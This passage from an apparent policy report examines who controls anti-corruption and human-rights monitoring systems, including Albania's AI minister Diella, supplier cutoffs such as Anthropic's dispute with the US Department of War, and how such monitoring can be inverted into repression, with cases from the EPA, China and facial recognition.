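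The people who control an AI monitor could misuse it too, for instance by searching the same messages for disloyal staff. Even a monitor that no one misuses could do harm if a legislature took a lack of alerts as proof of good conduct and cut back on human inspectors.

Researchers could start testing watchers without any leader's consent. Archives hold emails, transcripts and recordings, such as President Nixon's White House tapes, from governments and companies whose wrongdoing investigators have already established. A watcher could read these records, and researchers could compare its flags with the known offences. Models have probably learned about Watergate in training, so less famous archives would make a fairer test.

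## Who builds, owns and can switch off the monitoring

Researchers can test an AI monitoring system on old archives without asking anyone in power, but a government that wants to use one has to decide who will run it. That decision can matter more than the software's accuracy. The local authorities in Hunan that disliked Zero Trust could turn it off, so they did not need to evade detection.

The table gives answers to six questions worth asking about any monitoring system: who writes the rules, who holds the data, who sees the flags, who must act on them, who pays, and who can switch it off. It covers Brazil's ALICE, the test-ban treaty's sensor network, the Syrian Archive and the proposed AI watcher for leaders' messages.

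| | ALICE | Test-ban network | Syrian Archive | AI watcher (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | CGU, with advice from procurement specialists | Member states | Mnemonic | Not settled |
| Holds the data | CGU and other federal agencies | The treaty organisation, which shares it with member states | Mnemonic | The leader's office |
| Sees the flags | Users in 312 public bodies | Member states | Mnemonic's staff and partners | Human overseers, still undefined |
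| Must act | CGU's auditors, on the most serious alerts | Nobody; each state decides | Nobody; prosecutors can ask for material | Not settled |
| Pays | The federal government | Member states | Donors | Presumably the government |
| Can switch it off | CGU or the government | Each host state, for its own stations | Mnemonic, or donors by leaving | The leader, unless a law prevents it |

CGU appears in almost every row of ALICE's column. This makes the system easy to run but also to stop, because Brazil's president appoints the minister who heads CGU and can dismiss them. The audit court has a separate version of ALICE, which is a partial safeguard because the court assists Congress.

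A government can stop the test-ban network's stations on its own soil from sending data, but it can't shut down the whole network alone. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test in northern Russia killed at least five people and released radioactive material. Within days, several of the network's air-sampling stations in Russia stopped sending data to Vienna. Their operators blamed communication problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary anyway. Other sensors had already recorded the blast, so the missing data could hide only what it had released.

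### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system. Rama assigned it to oversee public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). When he brought Diella to parliament a week later, opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

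*Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that Diella's appointment is seen as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be adult, mentally competent citizens. The president's decree gave Prime Minister Rama direct responsibility for Diella. This is better for accountability than making the software itself a minister, because parliament can question a prime minister. But it also puts him in charge of the system that is supposed to check his own government's contracts.

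Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it guided people to the right service. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with OpenAI language models that Microsoft supplies through its cloud. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, for the German broadcaster DW, that Diella was technically still a chatbot five months after its appointment as minister. An IT expert Shehu interviewed saw no public evidence that it had begun to make decisions autonomously.

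Diella's work on tenders is still a plan. In July 2026 Rama expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). On 17 November he presented a new model of centralised purchasing, as Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports. In his speech, published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella was "being prepared" to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It would also assemble each bidder's paperwork from more than 40 public registers, but people would still make the decisions.

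More than a year after Diella's appointment, there is no sign that it has evaluated a single tender, and nobody can measure its effect on corruption. Prime Minister Rama has promised that it will be auditable and traceable at every step, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, but that promise means little until the government names an auditor who does not report to him. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a paper for the European Movement in Albania, argues that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations for using AI accountably.

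The government may not control the rights to Diella's face. The actor Anila Bisha says she licensed her face and voice for one year and only for the chatbot. She has sued for €1 million and asked a court to suspend their use in the meantime. The government says the claim has no basis.

### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, moved against eight people over AKSHI's tenders. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were put under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors accuse a criminal group of picking the winners in advance and using threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals. Three businessmen allegedly helped with fake invoices and sham bids. Police could not find the two alleged leaders, Ergys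 Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises further findings from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development.

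By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both AKSHI officials but had not indicted anyone. Albeu.com's *Arrestohet në Elbasan biznesmeni kontravers Ergys Agasi* (2026) reports that police arrested Agasi in Elbasan on 26 August, after he had spent about nine months on the run. The charges against him may have changed since December. Portali Fiks' *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit* reports his lawyer as saying that prosecutors had dropped an accusation of hostage-taking and added another charge. In October Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported that attention had turned to Agasi's links with Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, who was by then also under house arrest.

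The High Court has replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the authorities twice a month, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). She reported on 17 November, the day Rama presented his purchasing system. Top Channel says she is still under investigation, nearly a year after the first arrests.

If the allegations are true, software that screened AKSHI's tenders might have found little. In his November speech, Rama pointed out that only 23 percent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. A low share generally indicates competition, but sham bidders also lower it. A threat leaves no trace in a tender file except a withdrawn appeal. Software could reasonably flag a cluster of withdrawn appeals at one agency, but someone outside the agency would have to see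 the flag.

Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. The agency runs the state's databases and e-Albania. Nobody appears to have accused its leaders of tampering with Diella. But if they sold contracts, as prosecutors allege, they would have had a strong motive to tamper with a system that checked tenders, and their staff would have had the access. SPAK was better placed to investigate because it does not answer to Rama. On the day it acted against AKSHI, it also asked parliament to lift the deputy prime minister's immunity.

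### Guizhou's data chiefs

Guizhou, a province in south-western China, has built much of its recent growth on data centres. In 2015 its capital, Guiyang, began promoting a "data cage", a system that records officials' decisions in order to catch abuses of power. In February 2025 the province's disciplinary commission announced that it was investigating Jing Yaping, a former director of the provincial Big Data Development Administration who had retired in October 2024. Jing was the second head of the agency to be investigated in less than seven months, according to Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025).

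The announcement was a single line about "serious violations of discipline and law", the usual phrase for corruption, and did not suggest that either director had interfered with a monitoring system. Staff at an agency that deals with cloud companies and data centres have many simpler ways to take bribes. Still, Guizhou and Albania both show that technical staff can face the same temptations as the officials they help to monitor. When a government buys anti-corruption software, somebody other than the buyer should audit the purchase.

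### Satellite images of the Iran war

An honest operator can also lose a monitoring system if an outside supplier withholds a part of it, such as satellite images. Journalists and human rights groups rely heavily on Planet Labs, a US company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, the company started delaying images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict areas, first by four days and then by two weeks. In April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the wider conflict zone indefinitely at the US government's request, but would still release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

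The United States had a serious reason to ask for limits on images, since fresh ones can help an army aim missiles at bases and the people near them. But it was also fighting in the war, so the limits restricted what outsiders could find out about its own strikes. Human Rights Watch counted impact sites in Minab on an image taken on 4 March, but investigators studying a strike a few weeks later might have had to ask Planet for an exception or find a supplier that had not agreed to the limits.

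Withholding images for two weeks harms a warning system more than a war crimes investigation, though withholding them indefinitely harms both. A picture of troops massing outside a town is of little use to its residents after the attack, but an investigator can still use an old picture of a crater.

The US government can also cut off access to images it has paid for. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, it suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied images from Maxar, another American company. Maxar's own contracts with other customers continued.

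### Money for tracing abducted children

Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab spent years tracing Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken from occupied territory before it counted clusters of bodies in El Fasher. The US State Department paid for the tracing through a programme called the Conflict Observatory. In December 2024 the lab reported that it had identified 314 children in a Russian adoption and fostering programme.

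Early in 2025 the Trump administration ended the funding. In March members of Congress wrote that they had reason to believe the lab's data had been deleted. The State Department replied that the data still existed, and it later provided short-term money so that the lab could hand its files over to Europol, the EU's police agency. Private donations kept the lab open, and it reported on El Fasher that October.

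The lab survived, but its staff had to spend months raising money and protecting files. War crimes cases can take decades, far longer than most grants last. If a project depends on one government, its initial contract should specify who gets the evidence when the funding ends and set aside enough money for the transfer.

### The court's email

The International Criminal Court relies on American software, and the United States government is hostile to the court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

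It is disputed whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed Khan's account, though the result for him was the same. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official.

Washington later sanctioned several judges and both deputy prosecutors. In September 2025, according to Reuters, US officials were considering sanctions on the whole court. These would put the court's evidence at risk as well as its email, because the prosecutor's office kept that evidence in Microsoft's cloud, as the Guardian reported in January 2025. Prosecutors could be locked out of the files, and hashes would not restore their access.

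In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. That would protect everyday work such as email and documents. Moving a huge evidence archive and the tools that search it is a much bigger job.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

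In each of these cases a government cut off a service or money, or asked a company to do so. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) could use its Claude language models. Anthropic was supplying the models for classified work, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department had demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

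The department argued that the law and the chain of command should limit the armed forces, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

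Anthropic refused the final demand in late February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them six months to switch. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

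A supplier's limits can restrain a government where the legislature has not acted, but only weakly, because the government can switch to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement protected the same two limits, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Voters also have no say in a company's terms, which the company could change under a new owner or after a bad financial year.

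The president's order would also have covered any review tools an inspector general had built on Claude, even though the dispute had nothing to do with them. An oversight body that relied only on the tools OpenAI has promised would face the same risk.

### What the remedies cost

Publishing the data and code lets others continue the monitoring when an operator stops. Dozorro's volunteers can screen Ukrainian tenders without the buyers' permission because the data are public. But publication also lets cheats study the rules, and it reduces the privacy of relatives and witnesses. Secret records can't be published. Even when the code is public, outsiders need hashes to check that the government is running that code. An audit office can protect itself from a supplier by running a model with published weights on its own computers, but it then has to pay for hardware and engineers and may have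 to accept a weaker model.

Using several operators helps if they do not all depend on the same government. Suppose a human rights group buys satellite images from n American companies. Each company has a chance p of cutting the group off in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a chance c that Washington asks all of them to stop. The chance of losing every supplier is

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

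The table below uses invented values of 10 percent for p and 5 percent for c. The last row assumes that the foreign company also has a 10 percent chance of stopping, independently of the others.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American company | 14.5% |
| Two American companies | 6.0% |
| Three American companies | 5.1% |
| Two American companies and one foreign one | 0.6% |

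Adding a third American company reduces the risk very little, while adding a foreign one cuts it by nine-tenths. However, the group has to pay for three subscriptions, and the foreign company's government may want to hide something. When a system handles confidential files, each extra operator also adds another way for the files to leak.

The most direct way to protect a monitoring system from a leader who wants to switch it off is to give control of it to an audit court or the legislature. Albania could put Diella's tender checks under its supreme audit institution, which reports to parliament, and give them a separate budget. But the auditors might struggle to hire the engineers they need, and they would still depend on AKSHI for data. If the data stopped coming, parliament might not protest, because Rama's party has a majority there. The auditors should also control the checks without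 taking part in the award, because they cannot impartially judge a tender they helped to approve.

A much cheaper measure would be to make any shutdown visible. The system could publish a short signed message every day with the number of records it had processed, and the law could require a written explanation for any gap. A minister could still switch the system off, but the public would see that the messages had stopped.

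Copies held abroad protect an archive from deletion and from a hostile government at home. An archive can encrypt the copy and split the key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three can rebuild it but two together learn nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979. A government that raided one office could then neither open the copy nor destroy the key. This requires storage, regular tests that the copy still opens, and a legal agreement about who may ask for it. Witnesses who trusted one organisation with their names may not want five others involved in protecting those names.

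The owner of the computers matters as much as their location. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French data to the US authorities without French approval, even though the data were stored in Europe. An archive at risk of American sanctions therefore gains little by moving its files to an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. A backup also holds only what somebody has already collected, so no copy could supply the readings that the Russian stations stopped sending in 2019.

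## How monitoring of officials becomes a tool of repression

A system built to monitor powerful people can be used against their critics, rivals or subordinates instead, a misuse called inversion. For example, a program that reads officials' messages for signs of bribery could read the same messages for signs of dissent. Foreign backups and split keys protect a monitoring system from people who want to stop it, but they don't prevent inversion, because a government that misuses the system this way wants to keep it running.

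### Three changes that invert a system

The operators can change what a system looks for, for example from theft to disloyalty, or whom it monitors, for example from office-holders to journalists and opposition donors. Or the system can keep flagging the same offences by the same officials, while the ruler acts only on the flags against rivals.

| Change | What it takes | Where an outsider could notice it |
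|---|---|---|
| What the system looks for | New instructions, rules or training labels | The instructions, rules and labels |
| Whom it covers | A new list of names | The list, or a log of searches |
| Whose flags lead to punishment | No change to the software | Records of what happened after each flag |

Language models have made it much easier to change what a system looks for. An operator can switch a language model from looking for bribery in messages to looking for dissent by writing a new sentence in its instructions, whereas a classifier would first need a new set of labelled messages. Changing whom a record-linkage program covers is just as easy, because software that compares 50,000 officials with a list of company owners will do the same for 50,000 party donors.

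Selective punishment leaves the software untouched, so testing the detector or reading its code cannot reveal it.

### A purge in which everyone is guilty

In a hypothetical country, the ruler's faction and a rival faction each have 100 officials, 30 of whom are corrupt. A detector finds 24 of the corrupt officials in each faction. Investigators confirm all 48 cases and clear anyone the detector flagged by mistake. The ruler then punishes only the 24 corrupt officials in the rival faction.

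| | Rival faction | Ruler's faction |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupt officials | 30 | 30 |
| Confirmed flags | 24 | 24 |
| Officials punished | 24 | 0 |
| Punishments as a share of confirmed flags | 100% | 0% |

The detector's recall is 80 percent for both factions, so testing the software would reveal no bias. All 24 defendants are guilty, so an honest judge would convict them. Yet the rival faction has lost almost a quarter of its officials, while the ruler's faction has lost none.

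The ruler also holds proof against each of the 24 corrupt allies and can use it if their loyalty wavers. A better detector would make this worse. If it found all 30 corrupt officials on each side, the ruler could remove six more rivals and blackmail six more allies.

The last row of the table suggests a check. For each group, calculate

punishment rate = people punished / people with confirmed flags

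and compare the rates. If someone had picked 24 of the 48 guilty officials at random, the chance of picking only rivals would be about 1 in 32 trillion. Real favouritism is usually less blatant. Suppose the ruler punished 20 of the 24 rivals and 12 of the 24 allies, which gives rates of 83 and 50 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time, so the figures would justify an inquiry but would not prove a purge.

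Even a large gap between rivals and allies can have an innocent explanation, such as the rivals having stolen more, so the comparison should cover cases of similar seriousness. A ruler can also pass the check while protecting allies, by never screening them or by giving them lighter penalties. An outsider therefore needs to know how many people in each group the system screened and what penalty each guilty person received. The Brazilian proposal to audit each party's towns at equal rates covers only the screening.

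The check also requires knowing which group each official belongs to. This is harder for factions inside a ruling party than for parties, because factions don't publish membership lists and researchers have to guess from officials' home towns, universities and former jobs. And if the offence is disloyalty, equal punishment rates would show only that the ruler persecutes all groups at the same rate.

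### The allegation at the Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described a possible change in what officials are monitored for. Two unnamed people said Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to President Trump or Musk. The software was said to cover Microsoft Teams, which staff use for calls and chats. A third person familiar with the agency gave a similar account.

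This is weak evidence that the software existed. The sources described what appointees had told managers, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used the AI. The appointees could have been exaggerating to frighten people. One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning can silence people whether or not a program is reading their messages.

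The EPA told Reuters after publication that it was looking at AI to improve administrative efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. That did not directly answer the question about surveillance. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the report was "categorically false" and that the agency was not monitoring or transcribing calls, meetings or calendar entries. The spokesperson did not specifically mention written chats, although the general denial covers them.

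Several groups have filed public records requests to try to settle the matter. Within days of the report, the watchdog group American Oversight (2025) asked several agencies for documents. The privacy group EPIC (2025) then sent requests to the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where staff had reportedly faced similar monitoring. In March 2026, PEER (2026), which represents environmental civil servants, asked the EPA for any keyword lists and any scores that rated employees on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment". PEER said the EPA had still not explained in detail how it configured its AI tools or whether it used them in personnel decisions.

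None of these groups appears to have published a document that confirms or refutes the allegation. Some of the missing records may be DOGE's, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE can keep its records from the public. For now, the evidence for the claim consists of second-hand accounts from anonymous people, and the claim has been firmly denied.

There is much better evidence that the EPA acted against open critics, whom it could identify without AI. In July 2025 it put 139 employees on leave after they signed a letter criticising the administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025). A spokeswoman accused career officials of "unlawfully undermining" the administration's agenda. The leaders' willingness to penalise dissent makes the allegation about AI more plausible, but doesn't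 show that they searched anyone's messages.

Private groups were looking for disloyal staff too. *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff* (Bogardus, 2026) describes an email of 31 March 2025 in which an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, offered the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, the names and positions of employees who had criticised the president. The email does not show whether Zeldin accepted. In the preceding years, right-leaning activists had used public records requests to seek EPA employees' emails. Public records law, which lets citizens examine their government, can therefore also expose junior officials to reprisals from its leaders.

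Informers seem to have been less helpful. The EPA gave staff an email address for reporting diversity programmes, but told ProPublica that no employee had used the address to name a colleague still working on such programmes. Software that searched messages would not depend on anyone's willingness to inform on colleagues.

### How selective China's campaign has been

Researchers studying China have far more to work with than anonymous accounts, because the Communist Party publishes the names of many senior officials it investigates. *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) examines the first wave of President Xi Jinping's campaign, from late 2012 to 2015.

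Much of what Lorentzen and Lu found looks like real enforcement. More officials fell in cities where firms had complained most about corruption and the courts in a 2012 World Bank survey of 23 Chinese cities. City leaders who had been promoted despite slow economic growth and no obvious qualifications were also more likely to face charges. Lorentzen and Lu also mapped the ties between more than 1,000 accused officials. Bo Xilai, whom many saw as Xi's main rival, ranked only 49th in importance among them. If Xi had mainly wanted to destroy Bo's following, more of Bo's associates would presumably have fallen.

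Other researchers found that imports of conspicuous luxury goods fell and that the Party sharply reduced the discounts well-connected firms received on land. These changes would be hard to explain if the campaign had only removed Xi's enemies and let everyone else carry on as before.

But Xi's own associates were safe from the first wave. Of 322 top provincial leaders in 2012, it caught 27, and none of them shared a home province, university or former workplace with Xi. If such ties had made no difference, a result like that would occur about 3 percent of the time. Ties to the other six members of the Party's top committee gave no visible protection. The finding about Xi's ties needs some caution, because Marginal Revolution's *Is China's anti-corruption drive sincere?* (2016) quotes an abstract, apparently of an earlier draft, which concluded that even ties to top leaders offered little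 protection.

*Is the Chinese Anticorruption Campaign Authentic?* (2022) found a similar mix among company executives. Those under investigation tended to come from badly governed firms, but executives who had attended the same university as current central leaders were less likely to be investigated.

Favouritism can also begin after an investigation has started. *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes* (Trinh, 2025) compared provinces whose Party secretaries had personal ties to China's top leader with provinces whose secretaries did not. Investigations were equally likely in both groups, but in the connected provinces they took longer and ended in lighter penalties. In Vietnam, by contrast, connected provinces had fewer investigations, but ties did not affect the outcome once an investigation had begun.

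| | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| How connected provinces benefit | Slower cases and lighter penalties | Fewer investigations |
| Would comparing punishment rates reveal it? | Only if it counts severity and delay | No, because the protected officials never get a confirmed flag |

Together, the studies suggest that the campaign punished real corruption and also spared some of the leader's friends, though much less completely than the hypothetical purge did. These findings are consistent, because a self-interested ruler can have good reasons to enforce the law. Xi, Yao and Zhang argue in *Purifying the Leviathan* (2025) that leaders who tolerate corruption to keep their supporters happy turn against it once it threatens the regime.

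One possible innocent explanation is that Xi's associates were more honest than their colleagues. Outsiders can't test this, because the Party doesn't publish how many people it chose not to pursue despite having evidence against them. Closeness to Xi also hasn't protected everyone since then. The Party investigated Admiral Miao Hua, a longtime follower of Xi, in 2024 and dismissed him in June 2025, according to The Signal (2026).

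### From bribery to loyalty

The Party has also widened what its discipline system looks for. In *From Purge to Control*, Pei (2025) compared the Party's 2003 disciplinary code with the one adopted in 2023.

| Section of the code | Articles in 2003 | Articles in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political discipline | 15 | 28 |
| Organisational discipline | 12 | 17 |
| Integrity and other violations | 103 | 61 |

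The new offences include "seeking political patrons" and privately reading banned material online. The number of articles is a crude measure, because a shorter section may be better drafted. A better measure is Pei's sample of cases from 2023 and 2024, in which about 10 to 25 percent of the disciplined officials were accused under the newly added rules. The new offences therefore matter in practice but have not replaced the old ones.

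Pei concludes that the campaign now falls mainly on ordinary Party members. Officials up to county level made up about 37 percent of the people the Party punished in 2016 and less than 22 percent in 2024. The total number punished rose from 610,000 in 2023 to 889,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure probably covers the full year, although Pei says it covers only nine months. IBTimes UK's *China's Fortune Teller Purge*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the 2025 total at nearly one million and calls it the highest for any year under Xi. If the Party had already punished 889,000 people in the first nine months of 2024, the pace would have had to slow sharply for that year's total to stay below 2025's.

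Inspections mixed these purposes long before the latest code. Carothers (2021) classified 459 reforms that 30 institutions, mostly provincial governments, reported after a round of inspections in 2018. Just under 30 percent concerned corruption. The rest dealt with management, carrying out Party policy, and loyalty to Xi and the Party.

These studies describe choices made by people, and none shows software deciding whom to spare. But the digital supervision systems that China is now building will send their flags to the Party's discipline bodies, which will enforce the same disciplinary code.

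### One face-search tool, two kinds of suspect

Identification tools need even less adaptation than message readers, because a face search works the same way whoever is in the picture. Clearview AI, for example, gave Ukrainian agencies free accounts, and investigators there have used its software to help identify Russian soldiers suspected of war crimes. In 2023 Time reported that Ukrainian officials credited the software with identifying more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, though nobody outside Ukraine's government seems to have checked that figure.

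Police in Miami had already used Clearview's software after a 2020 protest over the killing of George Floyd. They used it to identify a woman they accused of throwing rocks at officers, according to the local television station NBC 6. Throwing rocks at people is a crime, and the department's policy barred searches for peaceful protesters, so the case is not evidence of repression. But in the arrest report, police wrote only that detectives had identified her through "investigative means". If police don't record a search, a court can't easily check whether they followed the policy.

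A Russian case shows what happens without such a policy. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police found him within days, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court accepted that police had used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and then to locate him in the metro, and the Russian government had not explicitly denied this. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, so the ruling had little effect there.

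### Would repressive governments build the tools anyway?

Moscow's police found Glukhin without help from war crimes investigators. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes how China already uses cameras, facial recognition and social media monitoring to track dissidents. It also reports that the US Department of Homeland Security confirmed using digital tools to search visa applicants' posts for "extremist" rhetoric. One could conclude that refusing to build such tools for auditors and human rights groups would weaken oversight without hindering repressive governments.

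Security services have the money and engineers to build their own monitoring tools, whereas a small audit office or human rights group often depends on software that somebody else has made. This is a good argument against refusing to build such tools at all. Human Rights Watch used AI to sort police footage from Rio, and choosing not to would not have weakened any secret police force.

The argument is less convincing where a government has not yet combined its data on officials. Linking records of their bank accounts, relatives and messages takes years of negotiation between departments. The departments' reluctance to share data, which frustrated the builders of Zero Trust, would also have slowed a purge. Once an honest government has linked the databases, a later one can misuse them almost immediately.

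Some tools are also easier than others to use against critics. A face search, a map of family ties or a program that reads private messages needs hardly any change to target protesters, while a program that compares catering prices is almost useless for that. It makes sense to build price checks without special restrictions but to limit what the more adaptable tools can do. For example, a war crimes archive could let investigators search its own footage for a named suspect without letting them upload a photograph from a demonstration.

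Unlike ordinary surveillance, anti-corruption tools also give a ruler a respectable charge to bring against rivals. A government that jails a rival for a proven bribe will probably face less protest at home and abroad than one that jails the same person for disloyalty. Repressive governments may build their own surveillance anyway, but foreign donors can decline to fund a corruption-detection tool if the ruler is free to ignore what it flags.

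### Which safeguard blocks which change

| Safeguard | Looking for disloyalty | Covering critics | Punishing only rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits in law | Forbids it | Forbids it if the law says whom the system may cover | No effect |
| Coverage restricted to office-holders | No effect | Protects outsiders but not junior officials | No effect |
| Published statistics on flags and sanctions | Reveals it if they list offences | Reveals it if they list people's positions | Reveals it if they compare groups |
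| Independent courts | Can stop it after someone sues | Can stop it after someone sues | Can rarely stop it, because the defendants are guilty |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps to expose it | Helps to expose it | Helps to expose it |

Purpose limits can work, but slowly. Federal workers and their unions sued in February 2025 over DOGE's access to systems at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. Judge Denise Cote granted a preliminary injunction that June. In October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken federal privacy law by opening records on tens of millions of past, present and aspiring federal workers without a credible reason, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). By then many DOGE staff had left the government and OPM had withdrawn their access. Cote has not yet decided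 on a remedy, and the workers want her to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted.

The ruling concerned access to records and did not find that anyone had searched them for disloyalty, but it shows that a legal limit may take effect long after people have seen or copied the data. Limits built into the software can apply sooner. For example, a system could refuse any search that lacks a case number and a listed offence, and only an outside body could have permission to change the list.

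Restricting coverage to office-holders would not have helped the EPA's staff, because they were officials themselves. A better rule would cover only people with the power to award contracts, make appointments or order the use of force. It would leave out a junior chemist's chats, but it would also miss theft by minor officials. When China created its National Supervision Commission in 2018, it extended anti-corruption checks from Party members to tens of millions of state employees. Carothers notes that this closed real gaps, such as misconduct by village committee members outside the Party.

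Published statistics are the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at selective punishment. China publishes how many people it punishes, broken down by rank and severity, but those totals can't reveal favouritism because they leave out people who were flagged but not punished. A government could also hide a purge by falsifying the figures or defining the groups in a way that conceals it. An audit court should therefore calculate punishment rates from the case files, which it can do without publishing names.

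Such figures could also make courts more useful. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution must produce some evidence that the government spared similar people before they can demand the prosecutors' files on the subject. Few defendants have that evidence, and a published gap in punishment rates might supply it. Courts offer much less protection where they answer to the ruler. Lorentzen and Lu found no announced Party investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. Judges can also have interests of their own. Ukraine's Constitutional Court, for example, struck down the asset checks that applied to its members.

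Usually an insider has to talk before a court or a journalist can act. The public knows about the allegation at the EPA only because people spoke anonymously to Reuters. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026) reports that seven former employees who had signed a declaration of dissent sued in July 2026 to get their jobs back. They say the agency chose them for dismissal because they had fewer job protections than other signatories. If they are right, whistleblower laws need to cover the staff who are easiest to fire.

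A whistleblower's account is also hard to confirm if the agency kept no record of what it did. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US National Archives advised agencies that they need not apply the usual retention rules to AI used for "personal convenience". This exemption is reasonable for an official who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, but an official who asked one to pick out the disloyal members of a team might also claim it. Unless the law clearly rules that out, investigators could have no records to examine.
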